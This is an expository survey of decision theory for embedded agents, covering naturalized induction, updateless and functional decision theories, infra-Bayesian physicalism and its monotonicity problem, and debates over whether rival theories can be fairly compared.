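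The commenter's main objection is about a robot that faces the choice repeatedly and has learned that the left-hand path is worth 10 and the right-hand path 5. To evaluate going right, the robot has to imagine a world in which its programming makes it go right despite this experience. The most plausible world of that kind may be very different from ours, and going right might be worth 100 there. Taylor replies that a world in which a program built to maximise its payoff goes right is stranger still, and that it is easier to suppose the robot wasn't built to maximise that payoff. She grants that this resembles the smoking lesion, because the choice is evidence of what kind of agent the robot is.

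Decision theories usually define consequences in terms of physics, and agency in terms of pursuing good consequences. Taylor has also proposed reversing this order, starting with an agent that can observe and act. On her account, the claim that striking a match will light it gets its meaning from an agent's ability to refute it by striking the match. Laws of physics are more general claims of the same kind.

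For this agent, "I will take the $5" can't be a law, because the agent can refute it by taking the $10. The agent may still believe that it runs on a particular computer. It could refute that belief by finding that the computer's recorded output differed from what it did. But it can't cause such a mismatch on purpose, because by the time it has simulated the computer up to the moment of choice, that moment has passed.

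A determinist can accept most of this, since some function may settle the agent's act even if the agent can't compute it in time. Taylor's account assumes that the agent can choose and doesn't derive this from physics. It does offer a natural diagnosis of the five-and-ten problem. The agent can test the claim "if I take the $10, I get nothing" by taking the $10, and a proof that it will take the $5 is no evidence for that claim. However, a single choice tests only the claim about the act the agent performs. To learn about the other bill, the agent would have to face the choice again and assume that the two occasions were alike.

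## An agent that must find itself in a physical description of the world

Taylor starts with an agent that can already observe and act. A physical description of the world might list the positions of particles, or the states of cells in a grid that changes by fixed rules, but nothing in it is labeled "I" or "my act". The researcher Caspar Oesterheld argued that this is a problem for both EDT and CDT. EDT, for example, requires P(w | o, a), the probability of a world model w given that the agent observes o and does a. To calculate this, the agent has to translate "I see o and do a" into a claim about particles or cells. CDT has the same problem with do(a). *Naturalized induction* is the general problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it as a physical process.

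### Three machines

Adding a third machine to one of Oesterheld's puzzles shows how much the translation matters. Three machines are in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the first button creates 1 unit of utility, pressing the second destroys 50, and pressing the third creates 100. You know that the first machine runs your program. The second runs different code that always gives the same output, just as two different sorting methods can produce the same list. The third presses its button with probability 1/2, so it matches your choice only by chance.

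"I press" could mean that the first machine presses, that the first two do, or that all three do. If you begin with probability 0.5 that your program presses, the expected utilities are:

| Machines that count as "me" | EDT: press | EDT: don't | CDT: press | CDT: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 50 | 26 | 25 |
| First and second | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All three | 51 | 0 | 51 | 0 |

In the first row, EDT infers that the second machine will do what the first does, so pressing is worth 1 − 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 1. CDT leaves the second machine's probability at 0.5, so pressing is worth 1 − 25 + 50 = 26. Counting another machine as you always changes CDT's advice, but it changes EDT's only if that machine is the lucky one. A causal theorist might say instead that you are one machine but don't know which. If the candidates are equally likely, the average gain from pressing is −24.5 with two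 candidates and 17 with three, so the advice is the same as in the table.

Counting the lucky machine seems clearly wrong. But if the agent's model is a single history of the cells, and the third machine happens to match the first in that history, the history doesn't show that the match is luck. To exclude the third machine, the agent needs to know what that machine would have done if the program's output had been different.

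EDT's answer also depends on whether the second machine counts as you if the first two machines are in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. Suppose the worlds are equally likely at first. If both machines count as you, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If only the first does, your own existence rules out the second world, and pressing is worth 1. CDT gives the same figures.

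Oesterheld considers the idea that a physical process runs a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. This would count the second machine as running the program, but not the third. He finds this definition inadequate because two processes can have the same outputs but very different experiences, which matters when an agent is using its experience to work out where it is. He also suspects that there is no objective fact about which program a physical process runs, since there seems to be no way to test such a claim.

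### A labelled place for the act

The problem does not arise in a dualistic model. Each hypothesis takes the agent's act as an input and returns an observation, so "I do a" already corresponds to a labelled input. Everitt and colleagues' three-variable model gives the act physical causes, but whoever draws the graph has still identified the agent in advance by labelling one variable a.

The laws of physics alone do not predict what a camera will record, so a dualistic agent's hypothesis also needs *bridge rules*, which translate between physical states and the agent's own observations and acts. Kosoy and Appel (2021) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that these rules can be very complicated even if the laws are simple, and that this undermines the usual reason for preferring simple hypotheses.

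A dualistic agent also finds some absurd hypotheses reasonable. Suppose someone throws a towel over its camera. The hypothesis that physics changes when every pixel goes black is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics when written in terms of pixels, so the agent takes it far too seriously. Written in terms of particles, the hypothesis is extremely complicated, because nothing in fundamental physics singles out that camera. The agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count a theory's explanation of how the agent came to exist as evidence for the theory.

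### Choosing an output instead of finding a body

Oesterheld thinks that logical decision theories, which evaluate the outputs of a computation, avoid the problem. In his version, the agent adds a fictional, non-physical copy of itself to every world model and reasons as if it were certainly that copy. It then uses EDT to infer facts about the physical world from the copy's choice. In the three-machine example, the agent doesn't have to decide which machine it is. The copy's output correlates perfectly with the first two machines and not at all with the third, so pressing is worth 1 and not pressing is worth 50.

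CDT can't use this method as it stands, because the fictional copy has no physical effects, so all its acts would be equally good. A causal theorist would have to say that the copy "logically causes" what the machines do, a view close to FDT.

The method also prevents the agent from learning anything from its own existence. In the version with two possible worlds, the agent refuses to press even if the second machine clearly isn't running its program, because it never rules out the second world. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive. He wonders whether the method is just a very wrong answer to the original question, since it identifies the agent with a fiction instead of any real machine.

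Wei Dai replied that his original updateless theory already included this kind of solution. He had intended it as a variant of EDT in which the act is "this source code implements this policy", and he asked what the fictional copy added. Oesterheld answered that his own theory was probably equivalent to the most natural evidential version of logical decision theory, but that he had proposed it for a different reason.

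Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the universe as a program that calls the agent's code S as a subroutine. When S receives input X, it works out how the universe-program would run for each possible output Y. If another part of the program uses different code S′ that always gives the same output as S, then choosing Y also settles what S′ returns. The second machine is an example. The agent doesn't explicitly update on X, because it can ignore any universe whose history doesn't depend on its output for X.

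Dai's theory replaces the search for a body with a question about mathematics, which the agent still has to answer. To estimate the consequences of each output, the agent relies on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but he left open how this would work. A defender can say that any capable agent needs to handle mathematical uncertainty anyway, but replacing the original problem is progress only if the mathematical one is easier to solve. The mathematical problem still includes finding every process equivalent to S, as drawing FDT's graph does. The theory also assumes that something has already turned physical events into the input X. If engineers add a new sensor, someone has to decide how its signals enter X, so part of the dualistic boundary remains.

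### Which programs the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel instead define what it means for a universe to run a program. They build on *infra-Bayesianism*, which replaces the agent's single probability distribution with a set of distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. The set represents *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that the agent can't assign definite probabilities to. An agent that is part of the world needs a way to represent this uncertainty because it is too small to contain an exact description of the whole world.

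A hypothesis in their theory is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x). Here y assigns an output to every program under consideration, and x is a complete physical state or history. y and x are linked because a working computer's screen shows the actual result of a calculation. The *bridge transform* adds a third element, α, which is the set of output assignments that the physical facts leave open. In the simplest case, it allows a combination (y, α, x) only if every assignment in α is possible together with x. The universe runs a program if all the assignments in α agree on that program's output.

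Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. A lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, which is 0.7 here. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe does not run the program can be at most one minus this distance, or 0.3. The universe would certainly run the program if the lamp always showed the output, but might not run it if the lamp didn't depend on the output.

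The first machine's behavior depends on your program's output, and so does the second's, if the hypothesis includes the fact that their outputs match. The third machine would behave the same way whatever your program's output, so its behavior is not evidence that your program is running.

The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that may be about to see a red room. The agent first supposes that its program raises the left hand when given "red room" as input, then supposes instead that it raises the right. If the physical world would differ between these cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The number of machines running the program on that input makes no difference. Kosoy thinks the number of copies isn't well defined,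 because it is unclear whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that calculates every byte twice, would count as two.

Utility depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips therefore wants the universe to run computations that simulate physics with many paperclips in it, and values real and simulated paperclips equally. To choose between policies, the agent considers, for each one, only the possibilities in which its program's outputs match that policy, and finds the worst expected utility among them. Kosoy regards the resulting behaviour as roughly equivalent to FDT. However, the agent doesn't treat an output as its choice if the universe runs its program only with false memories, because otherwise it could never rely on memory to learn.

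Kosoy and Appel also discuss whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. If a hypothesis already includes a program's output, the bridge transform counts that program as running, so which programs run seems to depend on what the agent knows. They suggest that the agent's knowledge is itself a physical fact, which other agents could recognise, but they don't finish the argument, so Oesterheld's doubt about objectivity still applies.

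### More programs can never be worse

The theory's main known difficulty is the *monotonicity principle*, under which a physicalist agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer programs. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a more detailed description of physics might reveal that it is. An agent that wanted to prevent a program from running would always have to assume the worst case, in which the program runs anyway.

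An agent that cares only about its own experiences of a red room and a green room must rank having both at least as high as having one, and having neither as the worst outcome. A selfish agent must treat death as the worst outcome and can never treat extra copies of itself as bad. Any agent of this kind must consider the destruction of everything it values worse than any amount of suffering. Most people would disagree. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, this problem follows from infra-Bayesianism itself and not only from the physicalism.

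Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also considered the possibilities that the formalism is wrong, that an agent can never be certain death is the end, and that we should accept the principle. About a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

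She has since developed a version without the principle, which Marcus Ogren describes in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). Its new bridge transform treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. This allows an agent to want to prevent suffering. But an agent that knows nothing about how computation and physics are related now concludes confidently that they are unrelated. If it then learns a program's output, it concludes that the program is running, a possibility it had excluded. More information should narrow the possibilities, as it did under the old transform. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents the biggest remaining gap.

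### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, reported the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent for simple decision problems. In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with a probability p of its choosing, and a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected payoff is

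10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

This rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. EDT has the same threshold for these prizes, so the test doesn't separate the two theories. The agent also had nothing to learn, because it started with the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy.

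A different experiment tests learning under Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses repeatedly between two options, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and another that does so with probability 0.7, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better option occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse. Its median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct figure.

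These experiments test infra-Bayesian learning and choice but not infra-Bayesian physicalism, because the program passes the agent's policy directly to the simulated environment. The agent therefore never has to find itself among the machines.

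## Comparing theories that define the agent differently

Decision theories can differ in several ways at once, so a disagreement about a case may have more than one source. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant separates three choices and arranges them as a cube:

- evidential or causal: whether the agent conditions on an option or asks what the option would bring about
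- updateful or updateless: whether it uses everything it has observed or ranks its options by their value before any observation
- physical or algorithmic: whether it regards itself as one physical object or as a computation

This gives eight theories. Ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful and physical, while FDT is updateless and algorithmic. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the exchange, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares meant to leave open whether FDT is evidential or causal, and wrote in causal terms because these were easier to explain. Yudkowsky's earlier *timeless decision theory* (2010) is roughly the updateful version of FDT.

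Abram Demski would further divide the choice between defining the agent physically and defining it as an algorithm. An agent can evaluate an act taken by one instance of itself, the same act taken by all its instances, or a whole policy. Someone who believes that they control all their instances may still evaluate only acts, not policies. Demski suspects that this was once common on LessWrong, where people could get Newcomb's problem right and still be confused by the version with transparent boxes.

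Evaluating policies is also different from being updateless. When Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates them, Demski gave counterfactual mugging, which is the earlier bet on a digit of pi but with a coin flip instead of the digit. An updateful agent that knows it has lost the coin flip refuses to pay, even if it evaluates policies, while an updateless agent pays.

### Six theories and their verdicts

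MacDermott and colleagues think the ontology makes no difference to an evidential theorist, so they treat the two ontologies as two notions of cause, which reduces the eight theories to six. An agent can condition, intervene in a physical causal model, or intervene in a logical-causal model, and each option has an updateful and an updateless version. As far as they know, updateful FDT had not appeared in the literature. They suggest modelling it by reversing the arrow from rule to choice, so that setting the choice also sets the rule.

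The first three columns below give their verdicts. The other two apply the same definitions to Ahmed's bet on the past and to a smoking lesion that changes the agent's decision rule without the agent noticing.

| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin | Smoking lesion | Bet on the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate | abstain | Bet 2 |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect | smoke | Bet 1 |
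| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate | smoke | Bet 2 |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate | abstain | Bet 2 |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect | smoke | Bet 1 |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | smoke | Bet 2 |

If the lesion worked only through an urge that the agent notices, the lesion column would change, and all six theories would recommend smoking. EDT would do so because of the tickle defence. Updateless EDT does not condition on the urge, but it would still recommend smoking because the agent's rule would be no evidence about the lesion.

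For the bet on the past, the table follows Ahmed, not Dorr, in assuming that CDT holds the distant past fixed. Updateless CDT recommends Bet 1 because changing Suzie's rule today would not affect the world millions of years ago. FDT's verdict depends on which graph it uses. In the natural graph, the proposition depends on the output of Suzie's algorithm, because anyone calculating what the past state leads to would have to calculate that output along the way.

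Comparing rows that differ in one choice shows what each verdict depends on. The verdict in the transparent-box case depends only on whether the theory is updateless, and the verdict in the lesion case depends only on whether it conditions or intervenes. In the twin case and the bet on the past, the two theories that use physical causation disagree with the other four. A causal theorist's verdict in these two cases would change if they conditioned instead of intervening or adopted the logical notion of cause, but not if they became updateless.

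In Newcomb's problem, any one of these changes is enough to turn a two-boxer into a one-boxer, so we can infer little about someone's theory from their taking one box. Schwarz noticed this while teaching the problem to undergraduates, when few of the one-boxers turned out to be evidential theorists. Since each change is enough by itself, none of them alone explains why FDT and CDT disagree about the problem.

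MacDermott and colleagues add that updateful FDT and EDT intuitively disagree about XOR blackmail, where EDT pays. Whether they disagree seems to depend on the order of updateful FDT's steps. If the FDT agent first updates its probability of a scandal on the message and then intervenes on its choice, paying only loses money, so it refuses. If it intervenes first and then conditions on the message, paying implies that there is no scandal, so it pays, as EDT does.

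Wei Dai intended his updateless decision theory to be an evidential theory with an algorithmic ontology, but the reduction to six theories does not include this as a separate category. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai's theory seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion. They prefer to class it with FDT because the two theories appear to use the same notion of dependence. If Dai's description is right, the choice of ontology can matter to an evidential theorist after all.

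### Whether the theories face the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares compare FDT with EDT and CDT case by case and conclude that FDT performs better. In 2022, Sylvester Kollin argued that this comparison is not meaningful. In his view, an ontology is separate from a decision theory. The ontology specifies what an agent is, and the decision theory prescribes choices for agents of that kind. Every decision problem contains at least one agent, so changing the ontology changes the problem.

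The twin case has two players and four possible outcomes on the physicalist view, but only one player, who is in both rooms, and two possible outcomes on the algorithmic view. CDT recommends defecting in the first problem, and FDT recommends cooperating in the second. Kollin compares this to a dispute between two hedonistic utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and pain matter but disagree about which beings are conscious. They will often recommend different acts, but that is not evidence for or against the ethical theory they share.

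Kollin illustrates the point with a parody, *genetic decision theory*, which counts everyone with the same genes as one agent. By this theory, if one identical twin cooperates, the other does too, so the theory recommends cooperating and seems to outperform CDT, just as FDT does. But the good result depends entirely on identifying with one's genes, which nobody has given a reason to do. He concludes that a theory's good results are no argument for its ontology.

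One reply is that an ontology can get facts wrong. Identical twins who grew up together sometimes make different decisions, and they know this. If a follower of genetic decision theory plays against a twin who follows CDT, the follower cooperates and gets nothing, while the twin defects and gets $1,001,000. Kollin agrees that this makes the genetic ontology a bad one. He says its fault is that it makes false predictions, and he thinks the debate about ontologies should be about such predictions.

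The reply weakens the parody. Genetic decision theory does well only by its own calculations, and anyone who counted the money would discover the mistake, whereas two exact copies that follow FDT do receive a million dollars each. However, accuracy does not decide between the physical and algorithmic ontologies. A causal theorist can know that the twin will make the same choice, or that a predictor has an exact copy of him in its head, and still think that a copy he cannot affect is irrelevant to what he should do.

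Kollin's claim that the problems are different also seems too strong. Both sides accept a description of the twin case as two machines, one program and a table of payments. Given that description, FDT and CDT recommend conflicting actions for the same machine, so their recommendations can be compared, but the two sides don't agree on how to judge which is better.

Kollin also applies his argument to the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a success for FDT and a failure for EDT. He argues that an algorithmic version of EDT would smoke too. An agent that smokes because its decision theory recommends it belongs to a different group from the people in the statistics, so its smoking is no evidence that it has the lesion. FDT's graph has a node for the decision procedure, but evidential theorists can use this node too, because it describes the structure of the world. If the lesion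 also influenced which theory people followed, the correlation would return, but Kollin considers that version of the problem unfair and uninteresting.

This argument works for the ordinary lesion case, but it doesn't need the algorithmic ontology, because a physical agent can also notice that it is choosing by calculation and that the smokers in the survey were not. The example therefore supports MacDermott and colleagues' view that the ontology makes no difference to evidential theorists. If the agent is a physical object, the other version is also hard to dismiss as unfair, since the agent's hidden state may well influence how it reasons.

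Kollin recommends fixing an ontology first and comparing theories only within it. If FDT and updateless CDT share an ontology, they are the same theory, and the real disagreement between FDT and CDT is about updatelessness. In his essay on commitment theory, Schmied treats the choice between evidential and causal reasoning as decision theory proper and puts updatelessness outside it. Kollin and Schmied both think that Yudkowsky and Soares combined two different subjects, but they disagree about which part of FDT is the decision theory.

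### Degrees of freedom and genuine choices

The philosopher Mariam Thalos argued in 2014 that the choice between conditioning and intervening itself depends on a view of what the world is like. If she is right, fixing an ontology first would not help. In her view, no decision theory can give a verdict without assumptions about the *degrees of freedom* in the situation, roughly the ways it can vary. EDT and CDT identify these differently, and she attributes their conflicting advice in the famous cases to this difference.

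In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT lets the act and the contents of the box vary separately, so it includes all four combinations. With a near-perfect predictor, EDT gives almost all the weight to two of them. The twin case has the same pattern, with both EDT and FDT excluding the mismatched outcomes. If Thalos is right, moving from CDT to EDT changes the problem in much the same sense as moving from a physical agent to an algorithm. Kollin's argument would then make EDT and CDT incomparable too, although he treats their disagreement as ordinary decision theory.

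Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, also traces the dispute to a disagreement about agency. He develops Meek and Glymour's proposal that both sides can use the evidential formula if they say exactly what the agent conditions on:

U(x) = Σᵧ P(y | decide(x)) V(decide(x), y),

where y is a state of the world and V the value of the outcome. An evidential theorist counts almost any act as a decision. A causal theorist can insist that a genuine decision is an intervention, with no causes among the other things in the model. Such a decision would be uncorrelated with the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so the formula would recommend two boxes. A person facing a reliable predictor should doubt that they are intervening. On this view they should set aside that possibility and choose as if they were, because standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices.

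Stern shows that the evidential formula can depart from CDT's advice even when choices are treated as interventions. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if smoking caused the low weight than if a genetic condition did. Because she knows about the low weight, even a decision to smoke that had no causes of its own would be evidence against the genetic condition. The evidential formula could therefore recommend smoking, although smoking does not prevent the condition.

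A further difficulty is that someone can rationally treat two things as correlated while believing that neither causes the other and that they have no common cause. To address both difficulties, Stern proposes that each option must have the same chance just before an agent makes a genuine choice. He argues that this condition would let the evidential formula reproduce CDT's advice, but he does not claim to have shown that choices actually satisfy it.

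The condition is very demanding for an agent inside its environment. In the parasite case, carriers are likely to pet the kitten and healthy agents are unlikely to. If these chances remain until the moment of decision, neither kind of agent makes a genuine choice. Either could still calculate what an unbiased version of itself should do, but it would need a reason to act on the result.

### What a test of performance holds fixed

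Running the theories against each other might avoid these questions. One commenter on Kollin's argument suggested a simulated world in which agents keep meeting predictors, police interrogators and drivers who rescue hitchhikers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran similar tournaments for strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The result would depend on how often each situation occurred. Frequent counterfactual muggings would favour FDT, while CDT would benefit from frequent cases like Schwarz's, in which a son shares a decision procedure with the father who chose whether to have him.

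The result would also depend on which agents are compared. In the transparent-box problem, supporters of either theory can choose a comparison that favours it. FDT agents leave with far more money on average, but among agents who find a full box, CDT agents get $1,000 more.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats comparisons between decision theories as experiments and asks what the experimenter should vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, taking two boxes does better in both Newcomb's problem and the transparent version. If the prediction may vary with the act, as an evidential theorist would want, taking one box does better in the original problem, but taking two does better in the transparent one. If the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory, one-boxing theories do better in both. In an ordinary smoking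 lesion problem, smoking does better whether the experimenter varies the act or the theory, because neither causes the lesion.

Greene prefers to vary the theory. He finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap, like bad luck or false beliefs, so he would remove differences in luck, belief and ability and see which decision makers do best. He also requires that rewards not depend on the name of the theory an agent follows. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because the predictor rewards one-boxing regardless of the agent's reason for it.

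The experiment gives a clear result for one agent and a predictor, but in the twin case the experimenter must decide how many machines to install the new theory on. Installing it on one machine leaves the other twin unchanged, so defecting does better, whereas installing it on both makes cooperating better. Choosing between these experiments means choosing between the physical and algorithmic ontologies, so the experiment cannot settle which ontology is right. Sjölander's population measure imposes a theory on everyone at once, so using it makes the same choice in advance.

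*Decision Theory Anti-realism* generalises this problem. The essay argues that "which theory is better?" is itself a question about what would happen if agents chose differently, and lists eight ways to make it precise. Four of them are, in simplified form:

- If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, which theory's choice would turn out better?
- Which actual agents do better, those whose choices fit one theory or those whose choices fit the other?
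- If a miracle changed the agent's makeup when it was created, which makeup would do better?
- Which programmers produce more successful agents?

CDT does best when the question is about a miracle at the moment of choice, because the predictor could not have foreseen the miracle. EDT does best when the question is about actual agents, almost by definition. The question about the agent's makeup resembles updateless CDT's calculation, and in the twin case defecting does better if the miracle changes only one twin. Programmers whose code runs on both machines should make it cooperate. The essay concludes that there is no further fact about which theory is best, just as nobody expects one model of computation to be the true one.

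One commenter answered that computer scientists can prove that some models of computation are more powerful than others. Another compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry, when people had several useful classifications and no obvious way to rank them until a much better one appeared. Both replies give good reasons not to conclude too much from the present disagreement. But decision theorists have no test for a better theory that is as neutral as the one for models of computation, where a more powerful model can do everything a weaker one can.

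Caspar Oesterheld suspects that finding a neutral measure is about as hard as finding the right decision theory, since each plausible measure corresponds closely to a plausible theory. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend this doubt to beliefs. In DiGiovanni's summary, every precise version of "performing better" that they know of either leaves too much open, as a ban on dominated strategies does; is a poor substitute for what the agent cares about, as past success is; or depends on assumptions that performance itself cannot justify.

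FDT's defenders sometimes answer that an agent that follows EDT or CDT would often choose to switch to FDT for later problems, while an FDT agent would keep following FDT. This is an advantage in problems where the prediction comes after the switch. It doesn't establish the algorithmic ontology, because a CDT agent whose twin already exists expects no benefit from changing only itself.

A theory that endorses its own use can still do worse than another theory. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) constructs a problem that shows this for any theory X. An agent may take one of two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 in it or an opaque one. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and otherwise contains $2,000. If X recommends the transparent box, a theory that recommends the opaque one earns $1,000 more. If X permits taking the opaque box,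 that box is empty, and a theory that recommends the transparent one earns more, or is at least more certain to get the $1,000.

Whoever sets up the boxes only needs to work out what X recommends, not predict the agent. The contents are the same for everyone who faces the problem, so a causal theorist can't complain that other agents had more money in front of them. Combining several theories and using whichever wins in each situation wouldn't help, because the same kind of problem could be set up for the combined theory.

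Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories do not face the same problem. He distinguishes three ways in which two decisions may be equivalent:

- **physical**: the same states, acts, consequences and utilities
- **experiential**: the same observations before choosing
- **epistemic**: the same probabilities for every proposition

A follower of X and a follower of a rival theory can face physically and experientially equivalent problems. But if they know which theory they follow, they expect to act differently, so their problems are not epistemically equivalent. Requiring epistemic equivalence would save X by ruling out the comparison. It would also rule out comparing an evidential and a causal theorist in Newcomb's problem if each could predict their own choice and so infer what is in the box.

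This is a difficulty for Kollin's proposal, because fixing an ontology would not make two agents' results comparable. The agents may agree completely about what an agent is and still not face the same problem by this standard. If the standard is physical equivalence instead, FDT and CDT are already comparable in the twin case, despite their different ontologies.

Kollin thinks that some ontologies are more reasonable than others, and that they can be judged without comparing winnings. Agency may be a high-level phenomenon, in which case a description of particles could be too detailed to capture it and an algorithm might be the right level of description. But replacing physics with logic creates hard problems, such as how to be uncertain about mathematics, which is a practical reason to keep the physical ontology. He also allows that someone might take cooperation between identical agents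 as a basic requirement without yet knowing whether an ontology or a decision theory should explain it. He doubts that the algorithmic ontology would produce cooperation between agents that are similar but not identical, and thinks that evidential reasoning would also be needed.
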